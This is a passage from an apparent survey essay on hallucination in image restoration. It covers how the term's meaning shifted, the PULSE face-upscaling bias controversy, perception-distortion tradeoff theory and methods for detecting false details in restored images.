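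Many researchers nevertheless scored removal against the original images, which still contained the object. In *Object Remover Performance Evaluation Methods using Class-wise Object Removal Images*, Oh, Shim and Lee (2024) photographed scenes without the objects and found that scores against these pictures differed from scores against the originals. Zhang and Zhuang also rejected the originals and used about 5,000 edited pictures in which the object had already been removed. This corrects the ranking, but the reference backgrounds are themselves edited.

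A better reference requires filming the scene twice. In *PROVE*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) set a camera on a tripod, recorded an object, removed it and recorded again, all within two minutes so that the light stayed the same. They kept 80 pairs of recordings after checks. Even with a true background for comparison, the average error over the whole frame can mislead. An object's leftover shadow covers few pixels and adds little to the average, but a viewer sees it at once.

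They also asked 20 people to rank the results of four removal programs on several collections of images and videos, and measured how well each score matched the participants' rankings. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. On the filmed pairs, PSNR over the whole frame reached 0.38. LPIPS, which also needs a reference, reached 0.68 when restricted to the gap. Their own score, which measures how closely the filling resembles its immediate surroundings and needs no reference, reached 0.70. So a measure of how well the filling blends in can predict people's preferences about as well as a comparison with the true background. But the participants were ranking removal quality and coherence, so agreement with their rankings can't establish that a background is correct.

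Scores that don't use a reference image have their own faults. Li and colleagues found that two common scores rose when they blurred the filled region. One of them, CFD, penalises hallucinated objects, in the modern sense of false ones. In a picture of a doll in front of a bicycle, it flagged the real seat behind the doll as a hallucination and rated the true background below the unedited photograph. An unedited photograph looks natural, so naturalness alone can't confirm a removal. *BeyondMasks* (2026) likewise finds that such scores can favour incomplete removals that blend with the scene.

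*VOR-Bench* (2026), a test for removing objects from video, uses separate scales from 1 to 5 for whether the object is gone, whether the filling blends in and whether it makes physical sense. None of the scales measures whether the filling matches the actual background, which is reasonable for a holiday video. But if a scratch covered a digit on a front door, a clean 3 and a clean 8 could both earn top marks on all three scales, even though at least one of them would be wrong.

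## How "hallucination" came to name an error

If software sharpens a blurred house number and draws a 3 where the door has an 8, researchers today would call the 3 a hallucination. In 2000, Baker and Kanade would have used the word for any pixels the software added, whether or not the digit was correct.

In ordinary English, "hallucinate" meant to be mistaken before it meant to see things that are not there. Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* dates the first sense to the 1500s and the second to about a century later. The earliest known example of the second sense is in a 1646 book by the physician Thomas Browne.

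### Both senses in the 1980s

Computer scientists used “hallucination” for a fault and for a technique well before 2000. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, quotes an early example of each.

Tait described the fault in his doctoral dissertation of December 1982, *Automatic summarising of English texts*. He criticised an earlier program, FRUMP, for finding the expected story in a text regardless of what the text said, and called this "the hallucination of matches". He was most troubled that FRUMP gave no sign of difficulty when this happened. He thought a program should instead produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text.

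The technique appears in Mjolsness's 1986 thesis, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*. Mjolsness wanted to clean up images of fingerprints so that computers could match them. He planned first to build a network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, a stage he called "hallucination". He would then modify the network so that it turned a real, noisy print into a similar but clean pattern. Face restorers such as GFP-GAN follow much the same plan.

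Pearson found no citation of Mjolsness in Baker and Kanade's report of 1999, so they may have arrived at the word independently.

### From bad translations to the dictionary

The negative sense spread through research on language. In a 2015 blog post about neural networks that generate text, Andrej Karpathy, who later helped found OpenAI, described one "hallucinating" web addresses that did not exist. *Confidently Nonsensical?* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) credits him with the first use of the word in modern deep learning.

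More serious cases soon appeared in translation, where neural systems sometimes produced fluent sentences that had nothing to do with the original. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces this problem to a 2017 paper. In 2018 researchers working with Google called such sentences hallucinations. They warned that even occasional ones could make users lose trust in a system, or leave them confident in a badly wrong translation. At about the same time, image-captioning researchers began to use the word for objects that a caption mentioned but the picture did not contain. This brought the negative sense into computer vision, where the positive one was already established.

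A translator has the whole original sentence and a caption writer has the whole picture, so neither needs to invent anything. But super-resolution software that enlarges a face has to add detail the input lacks, or leave the face blurred.

An influential survey by Ji and colleagues noted that the word had once been positive in computer vision, and defined hallucination in generated text as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". That definition does not transfer easily to images. Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, distinguish faithfulness (agreement with the source) from factuality (agreement with the real world). In the test by Iagaru and colleagues, a network restored a blurred 4 as a 9 that was consistent with the blurred image. The 9 was faithful to its source but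 false, so researchers had to compare it with the ground truth to call it a hallucination.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought the word to a much wider public. Maleki and colleagues reviewed 3,753 records from 14 databases and found 333 that defined AI hallucination in language models. Hardly any definitions from outside computer science predated ChatGPT. The researchers excluded face hallucination because it was not their subject, although their own history of the word began with that sense.

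In 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year and gave it a new definition. Under that definition, an artificial intelligence hallucinates when "it produces false information" (University of Cambridge, 2023), so an invented eyebrow that happens to be right is not a hallucination.

### What the label does

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues examined how researchers in natural language processing use the word "hallucination". They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in that field, up to March 2024 and kept 103 papers about hallucination. Only 44 defined the term, and the papers framed it in 31 different ways. Yet 87 tried to measure hallucination, so at least 43 tried to measure it without defining it.

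They also surveyed practitioners, contacting academics and graduate students at 15 universities chosen at random from the top 100 in the United States and recruiting others through social media and their own networks. Of the 221 people who responded to the 12-question survey, 171 completed it. More than 92 per cent saw hallucination as a weakness of language models, and about 10 per cent connected it with creativity, for instance in storytelling or image generation.

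When asked for a better term, 54 per cent of the survey's respondents kept "hallucination" or had nothing else to suggest. Of the rest, 40 per cent named "fabrication". One academic said that "hallucination" makes AI seem human, with senses that could deceive it. A few preferred "confabulation", the creation of false memories without intent to deceive, because "fabrication" sounded deliberate to them. The respondents had volunteered to answer questions about language models, and image researchers might have answered differently.

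Pearson, who teaches media and cultural studies, focuses more on who benefits from the label. He argues that calling a false answer a hallucination implies that the system usually perceives the world correctly and has had a lapse. A company can then admit to errors while suggesting that the rest of the output is sound. He prefers "bullshit", which Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu had proposed, because a chatbot produces true and false statements by the same process, one designed only to make them sound right. For the same reason, he recommends the older image-processing sense of "hallucination", which covered everything the software added.

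The writer Naomi Klein argued that AI's promoters chose the word "hallucination" because it excuses failures while supporting the myth of intelligent machines. Pearson agrees that it now has this effect but doubts that anyone planned it, since researchers were using the word decades before companies began selling chatbots.

His argument only partly fits restored images. The same process does draw both the correct eyebrow and the false one, and a viewer cannot tell them apart. But he also describes the image methods as indifferent to truth, which is unfair to Baker and Kanade, whose software favoured enlargements that agreed with the recorded pixels and who measured the error against real faces. The older sense also has a weakness, because it does not distinguish a guess that is right nine times in ten from one that is right one time in ten.

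### A small picture of Barack Obama

In June 2020 the detail invented by the face enlarger PULSE caused a public controversy. Duke University's press release *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020) had presented the detail as the achievement, describing the system as "imagining" eyelashes and stubble "that weren't there in the first place". It also said that PULSE could not identify people, and quoted one of PULSE's designers on possible uses in medicine and satellite imagery.

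PULSE searches for a face instead of sharpening the one it receives. It uses the first version of the StyleGAN face generator to turn a list of 512 numbers, *z*, into a portrait *G*(*z*) of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Starting from a random list, it adjusts the numbers to reduce the downscaling loss, the difference between the shrunken portrait and the small input *y*. After 100 rounds, which take about five seconds, the search has succeeded if

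‖*A*(*G*(*z*)) − *y*‖ ≤ ε

where *A* is the shrinking and ε is a small tolerance.

Many lists of numbers would make StyleGAN produce distorted faces or no face at all. StyleGAN was trained on random lists of 512 numbers. Treated as vectors, nearly all such lists have a length close to √512, or about 22.6, so PULSE searches only the surface of a sphere with that radius. This keeps the results realistic but limits them to the sort of people StyleGAN usually generates.

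Menon and colleagues, who designed PULSE, had 40 people rate eightfold enlargements and real photographs from 1 to 5. PULSE's enlargements averaged 3.60, and the photographs 3.74. PULSE's PSNR, a measure of how closely an image matches the original, was 22.01 decibels, below the 23.40 of plain interpolation. They put the PSNR comparison in an appendix and wrote that it had no meaningful implications for their work, since they were not trying to match the original pixel by pixel.

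On the weekend of 20 June someone shared a version that anybody could run. According to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, a reply soon showed its output for a small picture of Barack Obama. The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020) described the resulting face as having white skin, blue eyes and brown hair. Robert Ness, a machine-learning scientist, ran the code on pictures of himself and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and both came out looking white. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reported a similar result for the actress Lucy Liu.

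Such a face can pass the consistency check because a recorded colour depends on the light as well as the skin. A pale face in dim light may shrink to the same pixels as a darker face in bright light. Some of the faces in circulation may not have passed the check, since the first public code did not warn users when the search failed.

The white face was a convincing portrait with no visible errors. People knew it was wrong because they could recognise Obama in the blurred original.

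### Data, method or field

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the data. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, replied that biased datasets don't account for all the harms of machine learning. LeCun answered that he had meant only this case, where he thought the bias clearly came from the data.

There was good evidence for that. Menon and colleagues cited an analysis in which 72.6 per cent of StyleGAN's faces were white, 13.8 per cent Asian, 10.1 per cent Black and 3.4 per cent Indian. They also tested whether the search simply failed more often for people of colour, using 100 photographs from each of seven groups. The search found a matching face for 79.2 per cent of the Black people, 83.4 per cent of the white people and between 87 and 91 per cent of the others. White people had the second-lowest rate,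 so failed searches could not be the main cause. But the test measured only whether PULSE found a match, not whether the match looked like the person.

The artist Mario Klingemann suspected the search method. He told The Verge that he got more non-white faces when he used the same generator and the same small picture and started from different random points. Menon and colleagues also tried many starting points and saw no effect, but they gave no figures.

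Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, called it astounding that nobody had tested for the problem. PULSE's designers had evaluated it on photographs of celebrities, almost 90 per cent of them white. Sachit Menon, who is Indian, told The Register that PULSE had often made him look white when he tried it on himself. His colleague Alex Damian said that a more varied test set would have exposed the fault. Researcher Vidushi Marda wanted people to reconsider the institutions that build such systems, and Fabian Offert asked why anyone needed to demonstrate the method on faces. These criticisms explain how the fault escaped notice, which the data and the search cannot.

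Menon and colleagues revised their paper to include a section on bias and a model card, a standard summary of a system's uses and limits. In the card, they describe the face version "purely as an art project" and warn that it will not help to identify or reconstruct the original. The revised paper's introduction still lists disease diagnosis among the tasks that suffer when images are not sharp.

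The strongest evidence on the method came a year later, when Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, ran PULSE with a generator trained on 80 per cent dogs and 20 per cent cats. The method greatly amplified this imbalance. It restored 80 per cent of the cats as dogs but only 2 per cent of the dogs as cats. With the proportions reversed, it restored 98 per cent of the dogs as cats and 1 per cent of the cats as dogs.

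Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a blurred picture is twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog, and no picture is ever clearer than that. With four dogs to every cat, the probability of a dog is still

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

A program that always gives the likelier answer will therefore draw a dog every time, no matter how catlike the blur is. Jalal and colleagues proposed sampling at random from the posterior instead, which here would give a cat one time in three. Over many pictures, the output then has cats and dogs in their true proportions, and the program turns as many dogs into cats as cats into dogs.

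That kind of fairness can increase the total number of errors. If pictures of 80 dogs and 20 cats are blurred so badly that they carry no information, always answering "dog" gets 20 animals wrong, all of them cats. Random draws turn about 16 cats into dogs and 16 dogs into cats, which makes 32 errors, and each cat is still four times as likely as each dog to come out wrong. One could instead demand equal error rates for every group, but that requires a list of groups, which random draws don't need. Jalal and colleagues also proved that error rates cannot be equal for all groupings at once unless the restoration is perfect. For example, a method that treats white and Asian people equally cannot also treat white, South Asian and East Asian people equally if the blur hides the differences.

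Later tests support blaming both the training data and the method. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) found that several programs trained on unbalanced data made Black people's skin considerably lighter, and that training on balanced data brought the results closer to the originals for every group. The bias also varied with the method. It was especially strong in PULSE and weaker in some diffusion models, which produced blurrier faces. Researchers now call the fault the "White Obama" problem, and *Gone With the Bits* (2025) looks for similar bias in neural networks that compress photographs of faces.

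The Verge and The Register both reported the episode as a case of bias, and neither called the white face a hallucination. The revised PULSE paper still said that a good method should "hallucinate" detail, and it criticized pixel-accuracy training for discouraging this.

### Hallucination as a defect in restored images

Five years later, image researchers were building scores to detect hallucination and training their systems to avoid it. *Hallucination Score*, which researchers at the University of Waterloo and Samsung published in July 2025, gives as examples feathers added to a stone, altered writing and faces changed into someone else's. It warns that current generative models are too risky to use for phone zoom, because damaged content may bother users more than blur would.

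Its definition is lenient, however, and accepts new texture that nobody would notice. A detail counts as a hallucination if it could not plausibly have been in the small picture, or if it differs from the original in a way that a viewer would recognise as anomalous.

*VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, October 2026) uses a stricter definition. It counts as hallucination any loss or alteration of what the original shows, and any addition that the original does not support. If software gives a jumper a different but convincing knit, the new stitches may pass under the 2025 definition and count as a hallucination under the 2026 one.

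To test their score, Ryou and colleagues recruited 200 people to compare 540 enlargements with the originals. The participants rated hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), with instructions to ignore differences in sharpness. They were judging whether the content was right, which viewers in the SRGAN and PULSE studies never had to do.

### Why the meaning changed

Greater realism is one possible reason for the change, though some evidence counts against it. Realism does make errors harder to catch, since a guess that looks like a photograph is easy to mistake for a record. In the study by Ryou and colleagues, an automatic score of visual quality called MUSIQ had a correlation of −0.008 with the hallucination ratings, so how good a picture looked was no guide to whether its content was right. But *Hallucination Score* applies the word mainly to errors that people can see. If researchers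 had turned against hallucination because guesses had become undetectable, their definition would probably start with the undetectable ones. Tait's objection in 1982 was that the program gave no warning, which had nothing to do with realism.

A change in who used the software explains the new meaning of "hallucination" better than the move of restored images from demonstrations into uses where people rely on them as evidence. Once anyone could run PULSE, people tried it on faces they knew, and a phone's zoom likewise shows its owner a scene that is still in view. Both let viewers compare the image with the real face or scene, a comparison the designers' rating studies had left out. The order of events does not fit the other explanation well. Baker and Kanade had surveillance in mind from the beginning, while PULSE was only a demonstration and still caused an outcry. Ledig and colleagues had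 warned in 2016 that invented detail might not suit medicine or surveillance, yet the scores of 2025 and 2026 concern everyday photographs.

The third possible explanation is borrowing from language models, and the evidence that the word itself was borrowed is strong. The scores for enlarged photographs came after the new sense had reached the dictionary. They use models that handle both images and language as judges, and Ryou and colleagues adapted their method from tests of whether a generated image matches its description. But language models were not the only source. Captioning researchers had used the negative sense years earlier, and medical-imaging researchers used it in 2018 for tumours that software added to scans.

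Image researchers disapproved of invented detail before they began calling it "hallucination" in the sense that language models had made familiar. Ledig and colleagues had doubts about it in 2016, and critics of PULSE objected to a false face in 2020 without using the word.

### Invention that people ask for

Not everyone regards invented detail as a failure. Adobe sells Generative Fill as a feature of Photoshop, and other companies advertise upscaling that adds detail. Someone who asks Photoshop to put a hat on a friend wants an invented hat, and there is no real hat for it to match. The super-resolution contests of 2026 still award points for natural-looking texture without checking it against the original, and researchers still call one task "face hallucination".

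A high rate of hallucination can be harmless, even in medical research. Pilgram and colleagues generated artificial patient records, which let researchers work without exposing real people's data, and counted a record as a hallucination if it matched nobody in the real population. The median rate was 99.1 per cent. The rate hardly affected models trained on the artificial records to predict patients' outcomes. Where it made a significant difference, it lowered a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 by at most 0.0002.

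## Why more realistic restorations invent more

Viewers much preferred SRGAN's pictures to plain interpolation, although interpolation had the lower squared error. Researchers often blamed such results on their measures of error and looked for one that better matched human judgment. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this search cannot fully succeed. For any measure of error, there is a limit near which a method can improve realism or accuracy only by worsening the other.

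### Accuracy and realism

Blau and Michaeli define distortion as the average difference between the restoration and the real scene:

distortion = E[Δ(*x*, *x̂*)]

Here *x* is the scene and *x̂* is the restoration. Δ is any measure of difference that is zero when the two are identical, such as squared error, and E is the average over many scenes and recordings.

Perceptual quality depends on how closely restored images as a group resemble real images as a group:

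perceptual index = *d*(*p*, *p̂*)

The distribution *p* describes how often each possible image occurs among real images, and *p̂* describes how often it occurs in the method's output. The divergence *d* measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same, so a lower index means more realistic images.

This definition matches the test in which Dahl and colleagues asked online workers to pick out the camera's picture. Suppose a judge knows the distributions of real and restored images and sees one image, which is equally likely to be either. The judge's best guess is right with probability ½ + ½*d*, where *d* is the total variation distance between the distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. When the distributions match, *d* is 0 and even this judge is right only half the time.

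The index does not measure whether an image matches the particular scene it is meant to show. A program that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph would have a perfect index but very high distortion.

Blau and Michaeli consider the best index that any method could reach under each limit on distortion. Raising the limit can't make that index worse, because every method allowed before is still allowed. It is harder to show that the most accurate method is not already perfectly realistic. They proved that if the recording loses information and each recording has a single best answer under the distortion measure Δ, then whichever Δ is used, the most accurate method falls short of perfect realism in at least one slightly different version of the problem.

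In one particular problem, the most accurate guesses can also look realistic. Suppose a number is −1 or 1 equally often, and the recording adds noise. The guess most likely to be exactly right is the sign of the recorded value, and these guesses are −1 and 1 equally often, as the true numbers are. But if the number is occasionally 0, the same rule still never produces 0, and a judge could notice that zeros are missing.

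For most common divergences, the tradeoff between accuracy and realism is most severe at the two ends of the curve. A method that is already very accurate must lose a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate, and a very realistic one must become much less accurate to become slightly more realistic.

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, plotting an automatic realism score against six measures of error. On every plot, the corner for high accuracy and high realism was empty. Among the programs closest to that corner, the more realistic ones were less accurate. The tradeoff was weaker, but still present, for measures designed to reflect the content of an image rather than its pixels. The plots can't show exactly where the limit lies for photographs, since an empty corner may also mean that nobody has yet written a good enough program.

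### The factor of two

For squared error, a short calculation gives the price of realism. Let *m* be the posterior average for a given recording. A program knows nothing about the scene beyond the recording and its prior, so its expected error splits into two parts:

E‖*x* − *x̂*‖² = E‖*x* − *m*‖² + E‖*x̂* − *m*‖²

The first part is the error of the average, which no method can avoid. The second is how far the program's picture is from the average. There is no third part because the truth's differences from *m* average to zero, whatever the program draws. Sharp detail moves the picture away from *m*, which reduces the error when the guess is right but increases it on average.

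A random draw from the posterior has the same probabilities as the scene, so on average it departs from *m* by as much as the scene does. The two parts of its error are therefore equal, and the total is exactly twice the error of the average.

For the striped cloth, with its odds of 60 to 40, the average has an expected squared error of 9,600 per pixel. A random draw picks the wrong version 48 per cent of the time, which makes every pixel wrong by 200, so its expected squared error is 0.48 × 40,000, or 19,200 per pixel.

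Since random draws are perfectly realistic, perfect realism never has to cost more than a doubling of the squared error, or about 3 decibels of PSNR. It can cost less. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the whole curve for squared error. They measured realism by pairing each restored image with a real one so that the pairs differ as little as possible, then taking the root-mean-square difference. If the posterior average has error *D*₀ and lies at distance *g*₀ from real images, the lowest error possible at a smaller distance *g* is

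*D*₀ + (*g*₀ − *g*)²

Going halfway to perfect realism adds only a quarter of the error that going all the way would add. Freirich and colleagues proved that blending the average with the best perfectly realistic picture, in the right proportions, reaches every point in between.

A signal with mean 0 and variance 1 is recorded with noise of variance 1. The guess with the lowest average squared error is half the recorded value, and its error is 0.5. These guesses vary too little, with a variance of 0.5 instead of 1. Multiplying each by √2 corrects the variance, which makes the guesses perfectly realistic as a group, and raises the error only to 0.586. A random draw from the signal's distribution given the recorded value would raise it to 1.0.

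This reduction in error is possible because the recorded value gives some information about the signal, and stretching the guesses exaggerates a real difference. In the cloth example, the recording is always 100, so there is no difference to exaggerate, and no perfectly realistic method has a lower error than a random draw. Freirich and colleagues found that random draws have the lowest error of any realistic method when the data determine one part of the scene completely and give no information about the rest. They thought this was unlikely in most practical cases.

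A realistic restoration can be inconsistent with the data. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022) proves that, without noise, only a random draw from the posterior is both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent with the data. A program that always returns the same picture for the same input can't achieve both, unless the data determine the scene. According to *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023), such programs must behave erratically as they approach both goals.

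### From error to uncertainty

In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen and colleagues replaced average error with uncertainty, hoping to explain hallucination in the modern sense. They used entropy power to measure uncertainty in the difference between the restoration and the scene, for a given recording. Entropy describes how widely probability is spread over the possible values, and entropy power is the variance of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with the same entropy.

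They also used a stricter test of realism. For each recording, their *P* compares the range of pictures a method might return with the posterior, then averages over recordings. It is zero only if the method draws at random from the posterior. The stretched guesses pass Blau and Michaeli's test but fail this one, because the method returns one value where the posterior allows many.

Cohen and colleagues' worked example uses the same signal and noise, both with variance 1. Once the recording is known, the signal still has an uncertainty of 0.5. They considered methods that return the posterior average plus some random noise. With no added noise, the uncertainty of the error is 0.5, but the output for each recording never varies. To match the posterior, the method must add noise with a variance of 0.5, which raises the total to 1.0. For the cases in between, they give the formula

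*U*(*P*) = 0.5 × [1 + (*P* + 1 − √((*P* + 1)² − 1))²]

*U*(*P*) is the lowest possible uncertainty at each level of realism. It is 1.0 at *P* = 0, about 0.71 at *P* = 0.1 and about 0.54 at *P* = 1.

The last two figures are too low because of a slip in the derivation. *P* in this example is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two bell curves with the same centre depends on the ratio of their variances, but Cohen and colleagues used the ratio of their standard deviations. Correcting this removes the outer square from the formula and gives 0.82 and 0.63. The doubling from 0.5 to 1.0 does not change.

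### The general theorem

Cohen and colleagues' general result covers images with any number of pixel values, *d*, and uses a different divergence for *P*, the Rényi divergence of order ½. It places the lowest possible uncertainty between two limits:

*η* × *N* ≤ *U*(*P*) ≤ *η* × *N*_G

*N* is the uncertainty that remains about the scene once the recording is known. *N*_G is the corresponding figure for a Gaussian with the same variances and correlations, and is never smaller than *N*. The multiplier is

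*η* = 2e^(2*P*/*d*) − √((2e^(2*P*/*d*) − 1)² − 1)

It equals 2 at *P* = 0 and falls towards 1 as realism gets worse. A perfectly realistic restoration therefore has at least twice the remaining uncertainty, and exactly twice if the posterior is Gaussian.

The theorem assumes that the recording loses information, that the restoration depends on the scene only through the recording, and that scenes vary continuously, with well-defined, finite entropies. Otherwise it holds for any kind of image, damage or program. But the lower limit can be weak. Realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixels, so *N* may be close to zero, and doubling it then guarantees very little.

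The number of pixels matters because *η* depends on *P* divided by *d*. At *P* = 1, the multiplier is 1.04 for one pixel value, 1.75 for 100 and 1.97 for 10,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff becomes more severe in higher dimensions. But much of the effect comes from holding *P* fixed. When pixels vary independently, their mismatches add up, so a total of 1 requires a much closer match at each pixel when there are 10,000 pixels than when there is one. If the mismatch per pixel stays the same, *P* grows in proportion to *d* and the multiplier doesn't change.

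### What the experiments measured

Cohen and colleagues first tested fourfold enlargement on BSD100, a standard set of photographs. They compared networks trained for accuracy, such as EDSR, with generative ones, such as SRGAN, ESRGAN and EnhanceNet, and with diffusion models set to different amounts of randomness. They measured realism with three automatic scores (HyperIQA, LIQE and Q-Align) and distortion with mean squared error, PSNR and a structural-similarity score.

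No program combined high realism with low uncertainty. Among the programs closest to doing so, small gains in realism came with large increases in uncertainty, and uncertainty rose with distortion. The same pattern appeared when diffusion models filled gaps in pictures from SeeTrue, a collection of real and synthetic images.

Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so Cohen and colleagues used an upper bound. They measured how widely the errors spread in each independent direction and took the geometric mean of those spreads. If the errors average zero, the mean squared error per pixel is the ordinary mean of the same spreads. The two means should therefore rise together for almost any set of programs, so the link between uncertainty and distortion adds little independent support. A more direct estimate of entropy, on patches of 9 by 9 pixels, gave similar results.

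Cohen and colleagues showed inpainted pictures in order of realism and pointed to more hallucination in the more realistic ones. However, they did not count false details in their experiments, and instead plotted the spread of the errors.

A restoration can also be false without being uncertain in this sense, because entropy power measures how much the errors vary, not how large they are. Suppose a program answers 7 whatever value it receives. For a given recording, its error varies only because the signal could have several values, so its entropy power is 0.5, the lowest possible. A program that always returned a black picture would do equally well, as would a network that always restores a certain blurred 4 as a clean 9.

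SRGAN and the version of its network trained on squared error each return the same enlargement every time for a given input. By Cohen and colleagues' definitions, both therefore have the minimum uncertainty and are as unrealistic as possible, since one fixed picture cannot match a range of scenes. Their theorem therefore can't explain why SRGAN invents more texture than the other version. The split in squared error explains it better, because the texture moves SRGAN's pictures away from the average.

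Cohen and colleagues proved that a program that imitates the full range of possible scenes must return varied answers. However good the program is, this variation adds to the uncertainty already present. It makes some false details likely when the program shows only one of its answers, but it doesn't determine how many or how serious they are.

### Blur is not always safer

The most accurate picture can also mislead. As Blau and Michaeli point out, an average of valid images need not be a valid image. The faint stripes in the averaged cloth give only a weak indication of which threads are dark, and they make the contrast look lower than it is.

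Their experiment with handwritten digits shows a different failure. They mixed 54,000 digits with 5,400 blank images, added noise and restored each image to its most probable original. No other method is exactly right more often, but as the noise increased, more and more of the digits came back blank. Each digit image was slightly different and so had a tiny prior probability, while the identical blanks together made up 9 per cent of the collection.

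The tradeoff also doesn't explain all the errors in current realistic restorations. In the 2026 contest described by Chen and colleagues, the runner-up for visual quality had about six times the squared error of the winner. According to the theorem, a perfectly realistic method needs at most twice the lowest possible error, so the runner-up had far more error than realism requires.

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*, came closer by aiming directly for the most accurate picture that is still realistic. One network estimates the posterior average, and another moves it towards the distribution of real photographs by a nearly straight path. On a standard test of damaged celebrity faces, the method had the best FID (37.46) and the best PSNR (26.37 decibels) of 11 methods, compared with 46.72 and 24.99 for GFP-GAN. This is consistent with Blau and Michaeli, because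 a method short of the limit can improve on both scores at once.

Work from 2026 also tries to use the curve better rather than dispute it. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) and *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) build on the formula for squared error to offer ways to move along the curve. *When Latents Forget Pixels* (2026) reports that stronger generative priors still gain realism by following the small input less closely, and often add hallucinated detail. This is partly avoidable, because many of these models work on a compressed version of the picture that has lost some of the recorded evidence. The paper's remedy is to feed the original pixels back in during restoration. *Revisiting the Perception-Distortion Trade-off with Spatial-Semantic Guided Super-Resolution* (2026) reports clearer textures than GANs produce and fewer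 hallucinations than other diffusion methods.

### From average error to a false detail

Average error does not indicate which details are wrong. If every pixel in a 10,000-pixel picture is slightly too bright, with an error of 10, the mean squared error is 100. An error of 200 at every pixel in a single five-by-five patch gives the same result when all other pixels are correct, but that patch may show an object that was never there.

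*HalluGen* (2025) finds the same weakness in neural-network-based scores, which combine errors across the whole image and so miss small, isolated hallucinations. *CHEM* (2025) similarly objects that Cohen and colleagues' measure assesses a whole model and can't locate the risky parts of a picture.

Iagaru and colleagues extended the theory to individual details. They assume a method's pictures are realistic and match the recorded data to within the noise. Such a method can add a false detail only if that detail would change the recorded data by no more than twice the noise limit. If several realistic scenes fit the same recording, and the method returns nearly the same picture for it every time, the method must get at least one of those scenes wrong. The size of the false detail can approach half the distance between the two most different scenes that fit.

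Training a network on noisy copies of its images, a common way to make it more stable, doesn't remove this limit. The theorem applies only when a program's answers are realistic and nearly the same, so it doesn't cover blurred averages or programs that return several widely different pictures.

That exception matters when judging random draws. A set of draws can accurately show what the data leave undetermined, and a single draw misleads only if a viewer takes it for the true image. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) argues against ranking averages and random draws as if they were estimates of the same thing.

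Comparing draws can also help locate errors. *FixAnything* (2026), which cleans up computer-generated views of 3D scenes, ran its model five times on the same input. PSNR averaged 25.7 decibels in the quarter of pixels where the runs agreed most and 14.4 in the quarter where they differed most. That difference corresponds to roughly 13 times the squared error in the pixels where the runs differed most.

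## Where inference ends and fabrication begins

Every enlargement contains some inference, since even plain interpolation assumes that brightness changes smoothly between recorded pixels. Inferred detail becomes fabrication when someone presents it as observed and the evidence doesn't support it. Applying this distinction to a real picture requires a way to find false details and a rule for what counts as support, and researchers have proposed several of each.

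### Definitions and scores

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, separate errors that contradict the recorded data from errors that the prior introduces in the null space, the part of the scene that the data do not determine. They map each kind of error. For the measurement map, they reconstruct the part of the scene that the data determine, without a learned prior, and compare the restoration with it. The data provide no such reference for the null space, so for the null-space map they compare the restoration with the true scene.

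Suppose a striped cloth has pixel values of 200, 0, 200, 0, and the camera records only their average, 100. The software then returns 10, 210, 10, 210. These values average 110, so the measurement map shows an error of 10 at every pixel. Subtracting the averages leaves −100, +100, −100, +100 in the restoration and +100, −100, +100, −100 in the original, so the null-space map shows −200, +200, −200, +200. Anyone with the recording can compute the error of 10, but they need the original cloth to find the error of 200.

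If software leaves the null space empty, its null-space map is clean by definition. If the software had returned plain grey at 100, neither map would have shown an error, even though the picture would have had no stripes.

Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated MRI scans that kept one measurement in three. They compared a network trained on 2,500 images of adult brains with two methods that learn nothing from other scans. On new adult images, the network made visibly smaller null-space errors. On scans of children with epilepsy, taken on different machines, it lost that advantage and produced false structures. One false structure in the adult images appeared with all three methods. It came from simulated measurement errors, so it did not appear in the null-space map.

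*HalluGen* similarly distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the recording, from extrinsic ones, which fit the recording but not the scene. A consistency check can expose intrinsic hallucinations, but finding extrinsic ones requires the ground truth or knowledge of the subject. Even experts may disagree. When two experts marked the hallucinated patches in 50 images, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

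In HalluGen, researchers used a diffusion model to restore brain scans and deliberately introduced errors in chosen patches, pushing the output away from the recorded data (intrinsic errors) or away from the true scan (extrinsic errors). Two experts who tried to tell the results from ordinary restorations were right 50.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a detector that receives the recorded data and the restoration but not the true scan. Given one hallucinated image and one clean one, it ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time for intrinsic errors and 77 per cent for extrinsic ones. For the output of real restoration programs, the figure is 73 per cent.

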